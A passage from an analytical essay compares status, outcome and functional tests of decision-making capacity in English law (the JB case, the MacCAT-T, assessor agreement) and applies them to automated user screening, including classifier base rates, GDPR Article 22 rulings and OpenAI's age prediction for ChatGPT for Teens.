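The flag would be a reason to ask only if it led to questions about this decision. The chatbot might ask whether she takes any medicine that would make fasting dangerous, such as insulin, whether she knows which symptoms mean she should stop, and what she hopes to achieve. Her answers would have to be able to get her the plan she first asked for, because the questions would be pointless if the company had set the chatbot to refuse whatever she said. She would not fail for having odd reasons, or for deciding to take a risk she understood. The danger of the fast could determine how many questions she faced, and the chatbot could advise her against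 it, just as doctors remained free to advise C against refusing dialysis.

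## Incapacity found by testing the ability to make a particular decision

Under the functional approach, an assessor asks whether the person can do what the decision requires. In England and Wales, the test is in sections 2 and 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The UK Supreme Court explained how to apply it in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021).

JB was a 38-year-old man with autism and brain damage from severe epilepsy. He lived in a supported home, had one-to-one supervision whenever he went out, and badly wanted a sexual partner. He understood pregnancy, infection and contraception, and he knew that he could refuse sex. But in every session with Dr Susan Thrift, the psychologist who assessed him, he maintained that a woman who had agreed to sex could not change her mind partway through. The local authority asked the Court of Protection to rule on his capacity.

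### Naming the decision

The first judge, Roberts J, treated the decision as whether to *consent* to sexual relations. In her view, the information relevant to that decision did not include the other person's consent, so she declared that JB had capacity. The Court of Appeal thought the decision was whether to *engage in* sexual relations, because JB wanted to initiate them. Anyone making that decision has to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must keep consenting throughout. JB did not understand this, so the court set the declaration aside, and the UK Supreme Court agreed with its reasoning. The result changed because the judges described JB's decision differently, while his answers to Dr Thrift were the same at every stage.

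The next step is to identify the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice. Lord Stephens, who gave the judgment, rejected the argument by JB's barrister that harm to other people should not count because the Act exists to protect JB and not the public. The foreseeable consequences included prison for JB and serious harm to any woman he assaulted, and JB had to be able to understand both.

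Lord Stephens also held that nobody should have to foresee more consequences than people with full capacity ordinarily do. The barrister had cited a Crown Court manual that lists eight ways to prove a lack of consent, and said that people like JB would be set up to fail. But few people who have sex have read that manual, and JB did not need to know what was in it. An assessor can make almost anyone fail by asking for enough information. The Law Commission had seen this danger in medicine in 1991, when it warned that a doctor could insist on full comprehension of detailed technical matters.

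The decision being tested can be broad or narrow. If a woman in a long marriage develops dementia, the question may be whether she can decide about sex with her husband, and the risk of infection may be irrelevant. JB had no particular woman in mind, so the question in his case was about sex with any woman. An earlier judge had pointed out that a fresh assessment for every possible partner would be impracticable and a great intrusion into a person's private life.

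### Helping before testing

Under section 1(3), nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him decide have failed. A claim of incapacity fails if those making it cannot show that they took these steps. Under section 3(2), a person counts as able to understand the information if he can follow an explanation suited to his circumstances, for example in simple language or with pictures.

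In JB's case, the local authority engaged a psychologist to work with him on his attitudes to women and his understanding of consent. The pandemic disrupted the treatment, but JB took part in every session and seemed to become more motivated.

Help can also be much simpler. The Law Commission passed on advice that the assessor should see the person in familiar surroundings, perhaps with a relative or regular nurse in the room, and should repeat the assessment on another day before finding the person incapable. Otherwise, an assessor who explains the choice badly, or visits when the person is having a bad afternoon, may mistake confusion for inability.

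### The four abilities

Suppose a woman with early dementia has to decide whether to have a cataract operation. Under section 3(1), she is unable to make this decision if she lacks any one of four abilities.

She must first be able to understand the relevant information. She needs to know, in broad terms, that the surgeon would replace the cloudy lens in her eye, that she would probably see better afterwards, that there is a small risk of serious damage, and that her sight is likely to get worse if she does nothing. The assessor can ask her to explain this in her own words, since people can repeat a sentence without understanding it.

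She must also be able to retain the information, but only for long enough to decide. Under section 3(3), forgetting the conversation by the evening does not in itself make her incapable. Asking her again several minutes later is one way to check that her choice is stable.

She must also be able to use or weigh the information. If she can describe the operation accurately but has a delusion that the surgeon intends to blind her, she may be unable to use what she knows. This ability is the hardest to judge because the assessor can only infer the weighing from what she says. Many people with full capacity agree to a cataract operation because a neighbour was pleased with hers, and Lord Stephens held that the assessor must not expect a more refined analysis than such people usually carry out.

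Finally, she must be able to communicate her decision by some means. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005), very few people will fail this requirement, mainly some of those with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Someone who can blink for yes or no meets it. A person who cannot communicate at all may still, according to the notes, understand, retain and use information. Even if he has made a decision, the Act treats him as unable to make one because nobody can find out what he wants.

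### One decision at one time

If the woman fails the test for the cataract operation, she may still be able to choose where to live or what to do with her savings. Those decisions involve different information, and she may have thought about them for years. Her condition may also vary, so a finding on Monday may be wrong by Thursday. The Law Commission expected absolute incapacity to be rare except in patients in a coma.

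Before JB's hearing, both sides had agreed that he could not make decisions about his residence, care, contact with others or internet use. The court still had to consider separately whether he could make decisions about sexual relations.

But a finding about one decision can have a wide effect. Judges usually have to consider future decisions, so a finding that JB could not decide whether to have sex with any woman would apply to every woman he met. Since the law lets nobody else consent for him, he would lose all sexual relations until a reassessment found that he could make the decision. In that part of his life, the finding would have much the same effect as a status. Dr Thrift thought that the relevant effects of his autism were lifelong and unlikely to change, which makes it more important to check whether the therapy has helped.

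### The need for an impairment

Section 2(1) also requires the inability to result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Lord Stephens said that a court should first ask whether the person is unable to make the decision, and only then whether an impairment is the cause. The causal link between the impairment and the inability must be clear.

The order of assessment matters because an assessor who starts with a diagnosis may then find inability wherever she looks for it. The Code of Practice, which professionals must have regard to, puts the impairment first. Mental Capacity Law and Policy notes that nobody has updated the main code since it was published in 2007.

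Even when the two questions are asked in the right order, the second, about impairment, is a remnant of the status approach. Suppose that another man has no impairment but is just as unable as JB to understand that a woman can withdraw her consent, however patiently people explain it. He keeps his right to decide, and the criminal law deals with him if he commits an offence, whereas JB loses that right before committing one. The only legal difference between them is that JB belongs to the category of people with an impairment.

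A defender of the requirement could say that people like the second man are very rare, because someone who still cannot understand after so much help almost certainly has an impairment. The requirement would then rarely change the result for people who really are unable to decide. Its main use would be to stop assessors from classing stubborn, careless or eccentric people as "unable", which is what the Law Commission wanted it to do.

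The Act also keeps a status rule that puts an age limit on the functional test. Under section 2(5), the Act's powers over people who lack capacity do not apply to children under 16, with one exception.

### The MacCAT-T interview

Researchers have turned a similar list of abilities into a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. The scoping review *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* found it in 22 articles, more than any other measure of the ability to make healthcare decisions. The interview takes about 15 to 20 minutes and needs a trained examiner.

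The examiner first tells the patient about a medical condition, usually the patient's own, and its possible treatments, with their risks and benefits. She then asks questions and scores each answer 2 if it is adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the four scales. The last column of this table gives the nearest part of the English test.

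| Scale | What the examiner looks for | Score | English test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | The patient understands the condition, the treatment, and its risks and benefits | 0–6 | Understand |
| Appreciation | The patient accepts that the information applies to him and that treatment might help | 0–4 | Use or weigh |
| Reasoning | The patient compares the options, foresees their effects on his life, and makes a choice that follows from his own explanation | 0–8 | Use or weigh |
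| Expressing a choice | The patient states a clear choice | 0–2 | Communicate |

There is no separate scale for retention. There is also no total score or official pass mark, according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, although some researchers have proposed cut-offs. A patient who scores 6 for understanding and 1 for appreciation may know all the facts about his illness but deny that he has it. The examiner still has to decide whether he is able to choose.

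The choice of pass mark can decide the result. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, a study of consent to research, applied two sets of thresholds to the same 37 patients. With thresholds based on normative values, 31 patients fell short on at least one ability. With thresholds based on expert judgement, 23 did. The other eight of those 31 passed or failed on the same answers, depending on the thresholds used.

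An examiner could also end up applying the outcome approach when scoring two of the scales. She may give a low score for appreciation to a patient who disputes his diagnosis for sensible reasons. She may also find that a choice does not follow from the patient's explanation because she would have weighed his reasons differently. The Law Commission made this criticism of an earlier set of criteria, which included a similar test of reasoning. It thought a doctor might easily find a patient incompetent because the doctor did not accept that the patient's values could rationally determine the result.

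### How often assessors agree

If two competent assessors often reach opposite conclusions about the same person, the result depends partly on who happened to assess him. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which the assessors agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each find 90 per cent of patients capable. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, kappa is only 0.5.

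In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson, 1997), five physicians experienced in assessing people with dementia watched videotaped consent interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people. Each physician judged whether each person was competent, without knowing who had the diagnosis and without a scoring scheme for the final judgement. The review *Performing capacity evaluations* describes the agreement between the five as no better than chance.

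Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues (2006), in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, found much better agreement, with an average kappa of 0.76. They interviewed 40 patients on general medical wards, and a panel of experts judged the transcripts. The patients whom all the experts thought capable scored highest on the two capacity tools, those whom they all thought incapable scored lowest, and those on whom the experts disagreed scored in between.

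Assessors are most likely to disagree about borderline cases, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. People with mild Alzheimer's disease are often near the borderline, whereas a general medical ward also has patients who are obviously lucid or obviously delirious, and assessors easily agree about them. Raymont's result is therefore better evidence about ordinary hospital patients, and Marson's about the people for whom an assessment is most likely to matter.

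A structured interview helps assessors score the same answers in the same way. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, a study of patients in a secure hospital, trained psychiatrists interviewed patients together, and their scores on the MacCAT-T and a related tool agreed closely (kappa above 0.946). Joint interviews cannot measure whether a patient would give different answers to two doctors on different days.

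Whether a person is found to lack capacity can also depend on the instrument used. *Agreement Between Instruments for Rating Treatment Decisional Capacity* (Gurrera, Karel and colleagues, 2007) compared three instruments in 79 people in a study of mild to moderate dementia. Agreement on overall capacity was only fair. A hospital could train its staff to use one instrument very consistently and still reach different conclusions from a hospital that used another.

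High agreement would not prove that the assessors were right. If five doctors all assume that people with schizophrenia cannot refuse treatment, they will agree about every patient with that diagnosis.

### How assessors fall back on category and outcome

Many patients who cannot decide never have an assessment. In *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors* (2004), Raymont, Bingley and colleagues recruited 302 consecutive acute medical admissions. They assessed the patients with the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and checked whether the medical teams had recognised which patients lacked capacity. Incapacity was common, and the teams tended not to recognise it. The researchers suggested that screening for cognitive impairment could help find patients whose capacity was doubtful. Staff would use such a screen only to decide whom to assess, but they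 would also be checking people whom the law presumes to be capable.

Doctors who assess their patients can still reason from category or outcome. One study in the Law Commission's review of the American and Australian research describes a hypothetical doctor who sees an adult patient as childlike and so may doubt that she could look after children. If she agrees to be sterilised, he may accept her consent after very little questioning because he already thinks the operation is a good idea.

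Doctors can also adjust the standard to fit the patient's answer. Roth, Meisel and Lidz argued in 1977 that assessors tend to apply an easy test to a patient who accepts a treatment whose benefits outweigh its risks, and a demanding one to a patient who refuses it. If the risks outweigh the benefits, they do the reverse. An assessor who works this way will nearly always get the decision he wanted, and his notes will still show that he tested the patient's understanding.

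This research predates the English Act. It shows how assessors can go wrong, but not how many do so now. Still, together with the studies of agreement, it gives a more realistic standard for an automated screen than a perfect assessment. A screen that infers incapacity from a person's category may be no worse than a doctor who does the same, although a patient can ask the doctor to explain the decision.

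### The objection that the test itself discriminates

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, interpreted the right to equal recognition before the law in *General comment no. 1 (2014), Article 12, Equal recognition before the law*. It regards all three approaches as discriminatory, even with better assessors, because each takes away a person's legal capacity on the basis of a disability or poor decision-making skills. It also objects that states apply the functional approach in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that assessors presume they can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind.

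The first complaint is a strong objection to the English test. Because of section 2, only a person with an impairment can fail it, however badly other people make the same decision. Parliament could meet this complaint by removing the impairment requirement and testing everyone on ability alone. But that would let assessors take decisions away from more people, which the committee is unlikely to want.

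The second complaint is weaker. Marson's results suggest that experienced physicians can be overconfident about borderline patients. But courts have to judge what people understood or intended in many other cases, such as fraud trials, and they rely on what people said and did. The difficulty of judging minds is a good reason to require strong evidence of incapacity, though it does not show that nobody can ever have enough evidence.

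The committee's alternative is supported decision-making, in which other people help the person to decide and the decision remains legally hers. Suppose a woman with a learning disability wants to sell her flat. A friend she trusts could explain the offers, go with her to the solicitor, and help her say what she wants. The sale would be binding even if she would have failed a test of understanding. If nobody could discover her wishes after a serious effort, her supporters would act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on a judgement of her best interests.

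In English law, the Mental Capacity Act also requires support, but its purpose is to help the woman pass the test. If she still fails, someone else may decide for her. The committee would have the support continue and let her keep her authority to decide even if she failed.

Defenders of a functional test can reply that supported decision-making still needs one. Someone has to judge when the effort to discover the woman's wishes has failed, which means judging whether she can form and communicate them. The test can also protect her from her supporters. If her friend persuades her to sell him the flat for a tenth of its value, her inability to understand the price may be her best ground for undoing the sale. Someone who shares the committee's view could say that the law should set the sale aside because the friend exploited her. That would work well where there is clear evidence of pressure,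 but less well if he acted in good faith and she did not understand.

JB's case raises a harder problem because his decision could seriously harm someone else. Mental Capacity Law and Policy suggests that if everyone should be able to understand that a sexual partner must consent, it is not discriminatory to hold JB to the same standard. This seems right about the standard, but it does not answer the complaint that only people with an impairment are barred in advance from making the decision when they fall below it.

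The law now gives some effect to the wishes of people who fail the test. In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled on when care arrangements deprive someone of liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* (2026), a person who lacks the capacity to decide about her residence and care can validly consent to the arrangements by showing that she is content with them. The ruling does not change the test of capacity. In its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026), the Care Quality Commission told care providers that the requirements of the Mental Capacity Act were unchanged, and that this kind of consent did not count as consent to care and treatment.

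The ruling gives weight to a contented resident's feelings, as the committee would want. But care homes will probably need formal authorisation for fewer residents, so a resident who seems happy may lose a check on her care that she would still have if she objected. Staff would have to be sure that she was content and had not simply learned to do as she was told.

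## What an automated system infers when it screens every user

A psychologist like Dr Thrift can question the person she is assessing, but a service that screens its users usually asks them nothing and relies on data they produce by using it.

### From signals to a restriction

A hypothetical video service wants to keep under-18s away from violent films. It collects signals from every account, such as when the owner is active, what she watches and how long she has been a member. The company trains a classifier on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, and the classifier turns each account's signals into a score between 0 and 1. The software restricts every account that scores above a threshold the company chooses, say 0.6. A restricted user can appeal by proving her age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a live system with the same steps, where users appeal with a selfie or an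 identity document.

A score of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance that the user is a minor only if about 60 per cent of the accounts with that score belong to minors. The company would have to check this against known ages.

No one finds out whether the user can decide for herself to watch a violent film. If the company restricts her because it thinks she cannot, it relies on two inferences, as with any predicted category. It infers her age from signals, and her inability from her age. The company can test the first inference against passports, but the second is rarely tested, and a classifier's accuracy figures don't measure whether it is correct.

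### How many flagged users belong to the category

Two figures describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of the category's members that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-members that it leaves alone. To work out how likely a flag is to be right, one also needs the prevalence, which is the share of all users who belong to the category:

*M* = (*P* × *Se*) / (*P* × *Se* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*))

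Here *M* is the share of flagged users who are members, *P* is the prevalence, *Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* is the specificity. The numerator represents the flagged members, and the denominator represents everyone flagged.

Suppose the video service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 per cent are minors, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. It flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors. It also flags 5 per cent of the 900,000 adults, or 45,000 people. So a third of the 135,000 flagged users are adults, although the company could truthfully advertise that its classifier classifies 94.5 per cent of all users correctly.

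If the company sold the same classifier to a service for professionals, where only 1 per cent of users were minors, about 15 per cent of the flagged users would be minors. The classifier's error rates would be the same, and it would wrongly flag only slightly more adults per million users, but far fewer of the users would be minors.

### How many flagged users are unable to decide

Suppose that half of all minors and 5 per cent of adults are unable to make the decision about violent films. Then 45,000 of the flagged minors and 2,250 of the flagged adults are unable to make it, which is 35 per cent of all flagged users. The company has also restricted the other 87,750, who can decide for themselves. About half of them are adults whom the classifier mistook for minors, and the rest are minors it classified correctly.

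A better classifier would restrict fewer adults, but even a perfect one, which flagged all 100,000 minors and nobody else, would restrict 50,000 minors who can decide for themselves. To reduce that number, the company would have to use a narrower category, such as under-14s, or test each person's ability to decide.

The screen also fails to flag 5,000 minors and 42,750 adults who are unable to make the decision, slightly more people than it correctly flags. The company may be willing to leave those adults alone, as the law normally would. But then its rule protects people because they are young, and inability is at most part of the reason.

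The assumption that half of minors are unable to decide would also need to change with the decision. Most 16-year-olds can probably decide whether to watch a horror film, but fewer may be able to judge a loan agreement. If a single flag restricts the whole account, the company applies one answer to all these decisions.

### When the category is rare

False positives make up a much larger share of flagged users when few users belong to the category. If a condition affects 0.1 per cent of a million users, a classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity flags 900 of the 1,000 people who have it and 9,990 of the 999,000 who do not. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged users have the condition. Raising the specificity to 99.9 per cent would still leave slightly more false positives than true ones. Acute distress is probably closer to this case than to the example of minors.

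Whether 8 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the service shows all 10,890 of them a helpline number, the 9,990 who did not need it lose a few seconds. If it locks their accounts, it places a much more serious burden on those 9,990 for the sake of the other 900.

A second check can remove many of the errors. Suppose staff review every flagged account, confirming 90 per cent of the users who have the condition and clearing 90 per cent of those who don't. That leaves 810 true cases and 999 false ones, so about 45 per cent of the remaining flags are right. The reviewers would have to use evidence that the classifier did not have, or they would tend to repeat its mistakes.

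Many services screen the same users repeatedly, which creates more chances for error. If the false-positive rate were 1 per cent each month and errors were independent from month to month, about 11 per cent of users without the condition would receive at least one false flag in a year. In practice the errors would cluster, with some customers flagged repeatedly and most never flagged. A nurse who works nights and gambles small sums at four in the morning may look like an addict every month.

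### Moving the threshold

The company can trade one kind of error for another by moving its threshold. The next table shows invented results for the video service at three thresholds, with the original example in the middle row.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Flagged users who are minors | Flagged users unable to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
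| Low | 98% | 80% | 2,000 | 180,000 | 35% | 21% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 35% |
| High | 60% | 99.5% | 40,000 | 4,500 | 93% | 47% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30,000 more minors and restricts 40,500 more adults. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 8,000 more minors and restricts 135,000 more adults, or about 17 for each extra minor.

No statistic can show whether that is worthwhile, but the calculation for a patient's refusal of treatment applies here too. If *A* is now the harm of restricting an adult, and *L* the harm of leaving a minor unrestricted, the service should restrict anyone whose probability of being a minor is above *A*/(*A* + *L*). That cut-off is 10 per cent if *L* is nine times *A*. Even this ratio would not justify moving from the middle threshold to the low one, because *L* would have to be at least 17 times *A*.

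If the purpose is to protect people who are unable to decide, *L* must also allow for the minors who are able. Half of the minors in the example would not be harmed by an inability to decide, so counting every missed minor as harmed would set the threshold too low. A company may also add its own costs, such as a fine for missing a minor.

### Who has to prove what

Under the presumption of capacity, anyone who doubts an adult's capacity must prove that the adult lacks it. The screening chain reverses this burden, because it restricts users first and they must then prove they have capacity.

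Two-thirds of the users the video service flags are minors, so its inference that a flagged user is a minor meets the court's standard, the balance of probabilities. But only 35 per cent of flagged users are unable to decide, so if inability is the reason for the restriction, the service is probably wrong about any one of them. In the case of the rare condition, a flagged user probably does not even have the condition.

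Some services go further and restrict people they have no evidence about yet, such as new users, whose accounts have no history for a classifier to use. A reader's comment under Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* quotes OpenAI as saying that when it is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, "we default to a safer experience". The commenter approves of this but asks how long adults will have to wait to be recognised as adults. At the video service, where nine users in ten are adults, this default would initially be wrong about nine new users in ten.

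Screening is easier to reconcile with the presumption of capacity when it checks age, and proof is easy, than when it looks for addiction or distress. The presumption applies to adults, and a service checking age does not yet know whether the user is one. Similarly, a shop assistant who asks a young-looking customer for identification before selling her whisky is not calling her incapable. But a user screened for addiction or distress may be an adult whose age nobody disputes. The presumption already applies to her, and she has no document to show that she is well.

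Some people will not supply proof even where it exists. If 40 per cent of the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults never appeal, 18,000 stay restricted. Some will have no passport, some will not want to send a stranger their photograph, and some will not notice the restriction. The company would be wrong to treat their silence as evidence that the classifier was right. The European Data Protection Board (2025), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, said in *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* that services should, where reasonably possible, offer other methods to people who lack a suitable document or phone. It also thought that a service would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality if it checked every user's age for all its content, including content that is harmless and suitable for everyone.

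An appeal does not help minors who are able to decide. If every flagged adult appealed successfully, the company would still restrict 90,000 minors, half of whom could make the decision, and would stop restricting 2,250 adults who could not make it.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

The EU's main restriction on such systems is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention,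 express their view and contest the decision.

Dutch and Belgian courts have applied these words to restrictions on social media accounts. In October 2023 Danny Mekić posted a link on Twitter to a news story about criticism of European plans to scan private messages for child abuse material. Software picked up the Dutch word for child pornography and hid his account from searches. Twitter did not tell him, and he found out from other users. Five days later, after a further review, the company decided the restriction was a mistake and lifted it.

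Twitter argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the system's parameters. The Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, rejected this because nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. Human involvement would begin only when someone with the authority to change the restriction reviewed it, using all the relevant information. By that standard, having an employee merely approve whatever the classifier flags would not take a system outside Article 22.

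The court then asked whether the restriction was serious enough. Under the regulators' guidelines it used, a decision qualifies if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect on him, or at the extreme exclude or discriminate against him. The court found five days enough in this case because Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, and a report linking him to child abuse might have led the United States to refuse him entry. It faulted Twitter for failing to inform him, not for restricting the account while it investigated, and ordered the company to explain the automated decision. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal later rejected most of the company's attempts to withhold his data as trade secrets.

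Meta deleted a politician's Facebook posts, put warnings on his page and reduced the number of people who saw what he wrote. The Ghent Court of Appeal in Belgium held that only the reduced reach affected him seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, because a politician needs to spread his message (Stolle, 2024, *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*). The court acknowledged that the contract exception can cover enforcing a platform's rules, but held that this restriction was unlawful because Meta had imposed it without human intervention and given him no way to contest it.

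Neither case involved a predicted age, addiction or mental state, but they suggest that the same restriction could fall under Article 22 for one user and not for another. Someone who cannot watch violent films for a weekend probably has no claim, but a film critic who loses access to them for three months might. The European Data Protection Board says that fully automated age checks can have legal effects, for example on freedom of expression, or at least affect people in a similarly significant way, depending on the content or service. It therefore wants services to provide redress for anyone whose age they get wrong.

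The Board also notes that, according to the GDPR's recitals, solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child, which creates a difficulty for a system designed to find children. The Board accepts exceptions in limited circumstances, such as where the decision is necessary to protect children's welfare, so a service would have to show that its restriction protects them.

Article 22 is more useful for challenging the inference that a user is a minor than the inference that a minor lacks capacity. It may entitle an adult flagged as a minor to have a person check her passport. A 17-year-old may also be entitled to a human reviewer, but the reviewer can confirm his date of birth and leave the restriction in place, because the article doesn't require anyone to ask whether he understands what he wants to watch.

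Article 22 of the GDPR may change. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission's proposed reform would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. The UK has already replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D.

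### Four questions to ask about a system

Besides asking what evidence would lift a restriction, one can ask what triggers it, how many decisions it covers and how long it lasts.

| Question | Status | Outcome | Functional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the restriction? | Signs that the user belongs to a category | The content or likely result of the request | Evidence that the user cannot understand or weigh this decision |
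| How many decisions does it cover? | All those the company closes to the category, often across the whole account | The request and others like it | The decision tested |
| How long does it last? | As long as the company places the user in the category | Until the user asks for something else | Until the user's ability changes or a new test finds it |
| What evidence lifts it? | Proof that the user does not belong to the category | None, but a different request will succeed | Proof that the user can make the decision |

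The video service takes the status approach on every row, but other systems mix approaches. A betting site might suspend a customer's account after he loses £2,000 in one night, and reopen it only when he produces a letter from a clinic saying that he is not addicted. The trigger is an outcome, but the site then assigns him a status, because the restriction covers every bet he might make and lasts until he proves that he does not belong to a category.

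The trigger can be misleading because the same words can be evidence of different things. If a user asks a chatbot for help with school algebra, a classifier may count the request as a sign of youth. The system has examined the content of the request, but this is not the outcome approach because nobody objects to a user asking for help with algebra.

The conditions for lifting a restriction are usually the best guide to which approach a company is using, because they show which facts it treats as irrelevant. A 17-year-old at the video service could explain what is in the film, why it might upset him and what he would do if it did, and he would still be restricted because of his age. If the betting site reopened the account once the customer could state his losses and weigh another loss against his rent, it would be lifting the restriction on functional grounds, even though it had imposed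 it because of the outcome of one night.

Some restrictions stay in place whatever the evidence. If a site made every customer wait a day before raising a deposit limit, that would be an ordinary product restriction. If it imposed the wait only on customers whom a classifier had labelled as addicted, it would be applying a status rule for a day, and a customer who was not addicted would have no time to prove the label wrong.

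## Minors: predicted age and restricted accounts

ChatGPT runs a screen like the video service's on a much larger scale. Its developer, OpenAI, announced in September 2025 that it was developing a way to identify teenagers automatically. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* links the announcement to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT enabled him. OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026, and on 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version for users it judges to be minors.

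### How OpenAI predicts a user's age

OpenAI restricts an account at once if the user gives an age between 13 and 17. Otherwise, it restricts the account if a model estimates that the user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. The company's help page adds the general topics of conversation. The prediction can overrule the stated date of birth, so an adult who gave her true age may still get the version for teenagers.

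These signals describe an account, which more than one person may use. Pragya Misra of OpenAI India said in The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* that the restrictions follow the account, not the device. A father and daughter who share a laptop can each get the right version if they have separate accounts. If the daughter does her homework on her father's account, its signals describe neither of them.

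OpenAI keeps predicting a user's age after the account is open. A later prediction can move someone into the restricted version after months in the adult one. OpenAI then sends an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the account stays active in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledged in *Building towards age prediction*, an earlier statement of its plans, that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, and it chose to restrict users when it was unsure of their age.

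### What changes for a restricted user

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of rules and features that OpenAI turns on for certain accounts, not a separate app. It limits graphic violence, viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The January list also included depictions of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings.

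Some of the new features leave the decision with the user. If a teenager seems to be trying to avoid doing an assignment, a reminder offers Study Mode, which gives hints and questions instead of an answer. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media charity Common Sense Media, describes a test of these reminders with Study Mode off. The reminders appeared in 91 per cent of runs, but ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments. The Institute reasonably counts this as a failure to protect learning, though a pupil who sees the reminder and carries on has rejected advice.

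The content limits are different because the teenager cannot turn off the "Reduce sensitive content" setting, which is on by default. When the chatbot declines a 17-year-old's request for a violent role play because of his age, it overrides his choice.

The limits still allow advice on many personal subjects. The Youth AI Safety Institute found ChatGPT's advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty generally appropriate for the account's age. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role play but handled violent role play less reliably. In one test, it declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence. The limits may therefore block less than their stated terms suggest, though users cannot know in advance which requests ChatGPT will accept.

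### Proving that one is an adult

In January, OpenAI promised that adults wrongly placed in the restricted version would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". According to its help page, the only adults who can now verify at any time are those whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version. Everyone else has to check whether their account is eligible. The phone app has also been showing the "Verify age" option to people who cannot use it, which OpenAI describes as a temporary fault.

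The help page does not explain why some accounts are ineligible. The guarantee covers only people who had the adult version and lost it, so it excludes adults whom the system restricted from the first day. Those adults seem to need it more, because predictions about new accounts are probably the least reliable.

Eligible users prove their age through Persona, an outside company. It may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once a user has verified her age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

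Estimating age from a selfie is another prediction, whereas an identity document records a date of birth. A 22-year-old might be classified as a minor first because she asks about coursework and again because she looks 16 in her selfie. She would then need an identity document to establish that she is an adult.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults, including some paying subscribers, have been put in the restricted version. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for one. TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night users and people who ask about teenage subjects are most at risk, which is plausible given the signals, but it has no data on who was flagged. The complaints show that OpenAI makes these errors, but they can't be used to estimate how common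 the errors are, because adults who never noticed the change had no reason to complain.

An adult who refuses to verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions, so a false positive is less serious than losing the account, and perhaps easier to ignore. Someone who uses the chatbot for spreadsheets may never run into a limit, but a novelist working on a murder scene might run into one every day, and would have to either give up some privacy to verify her age or accept limits on her work.

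### How often the predictions are wrong

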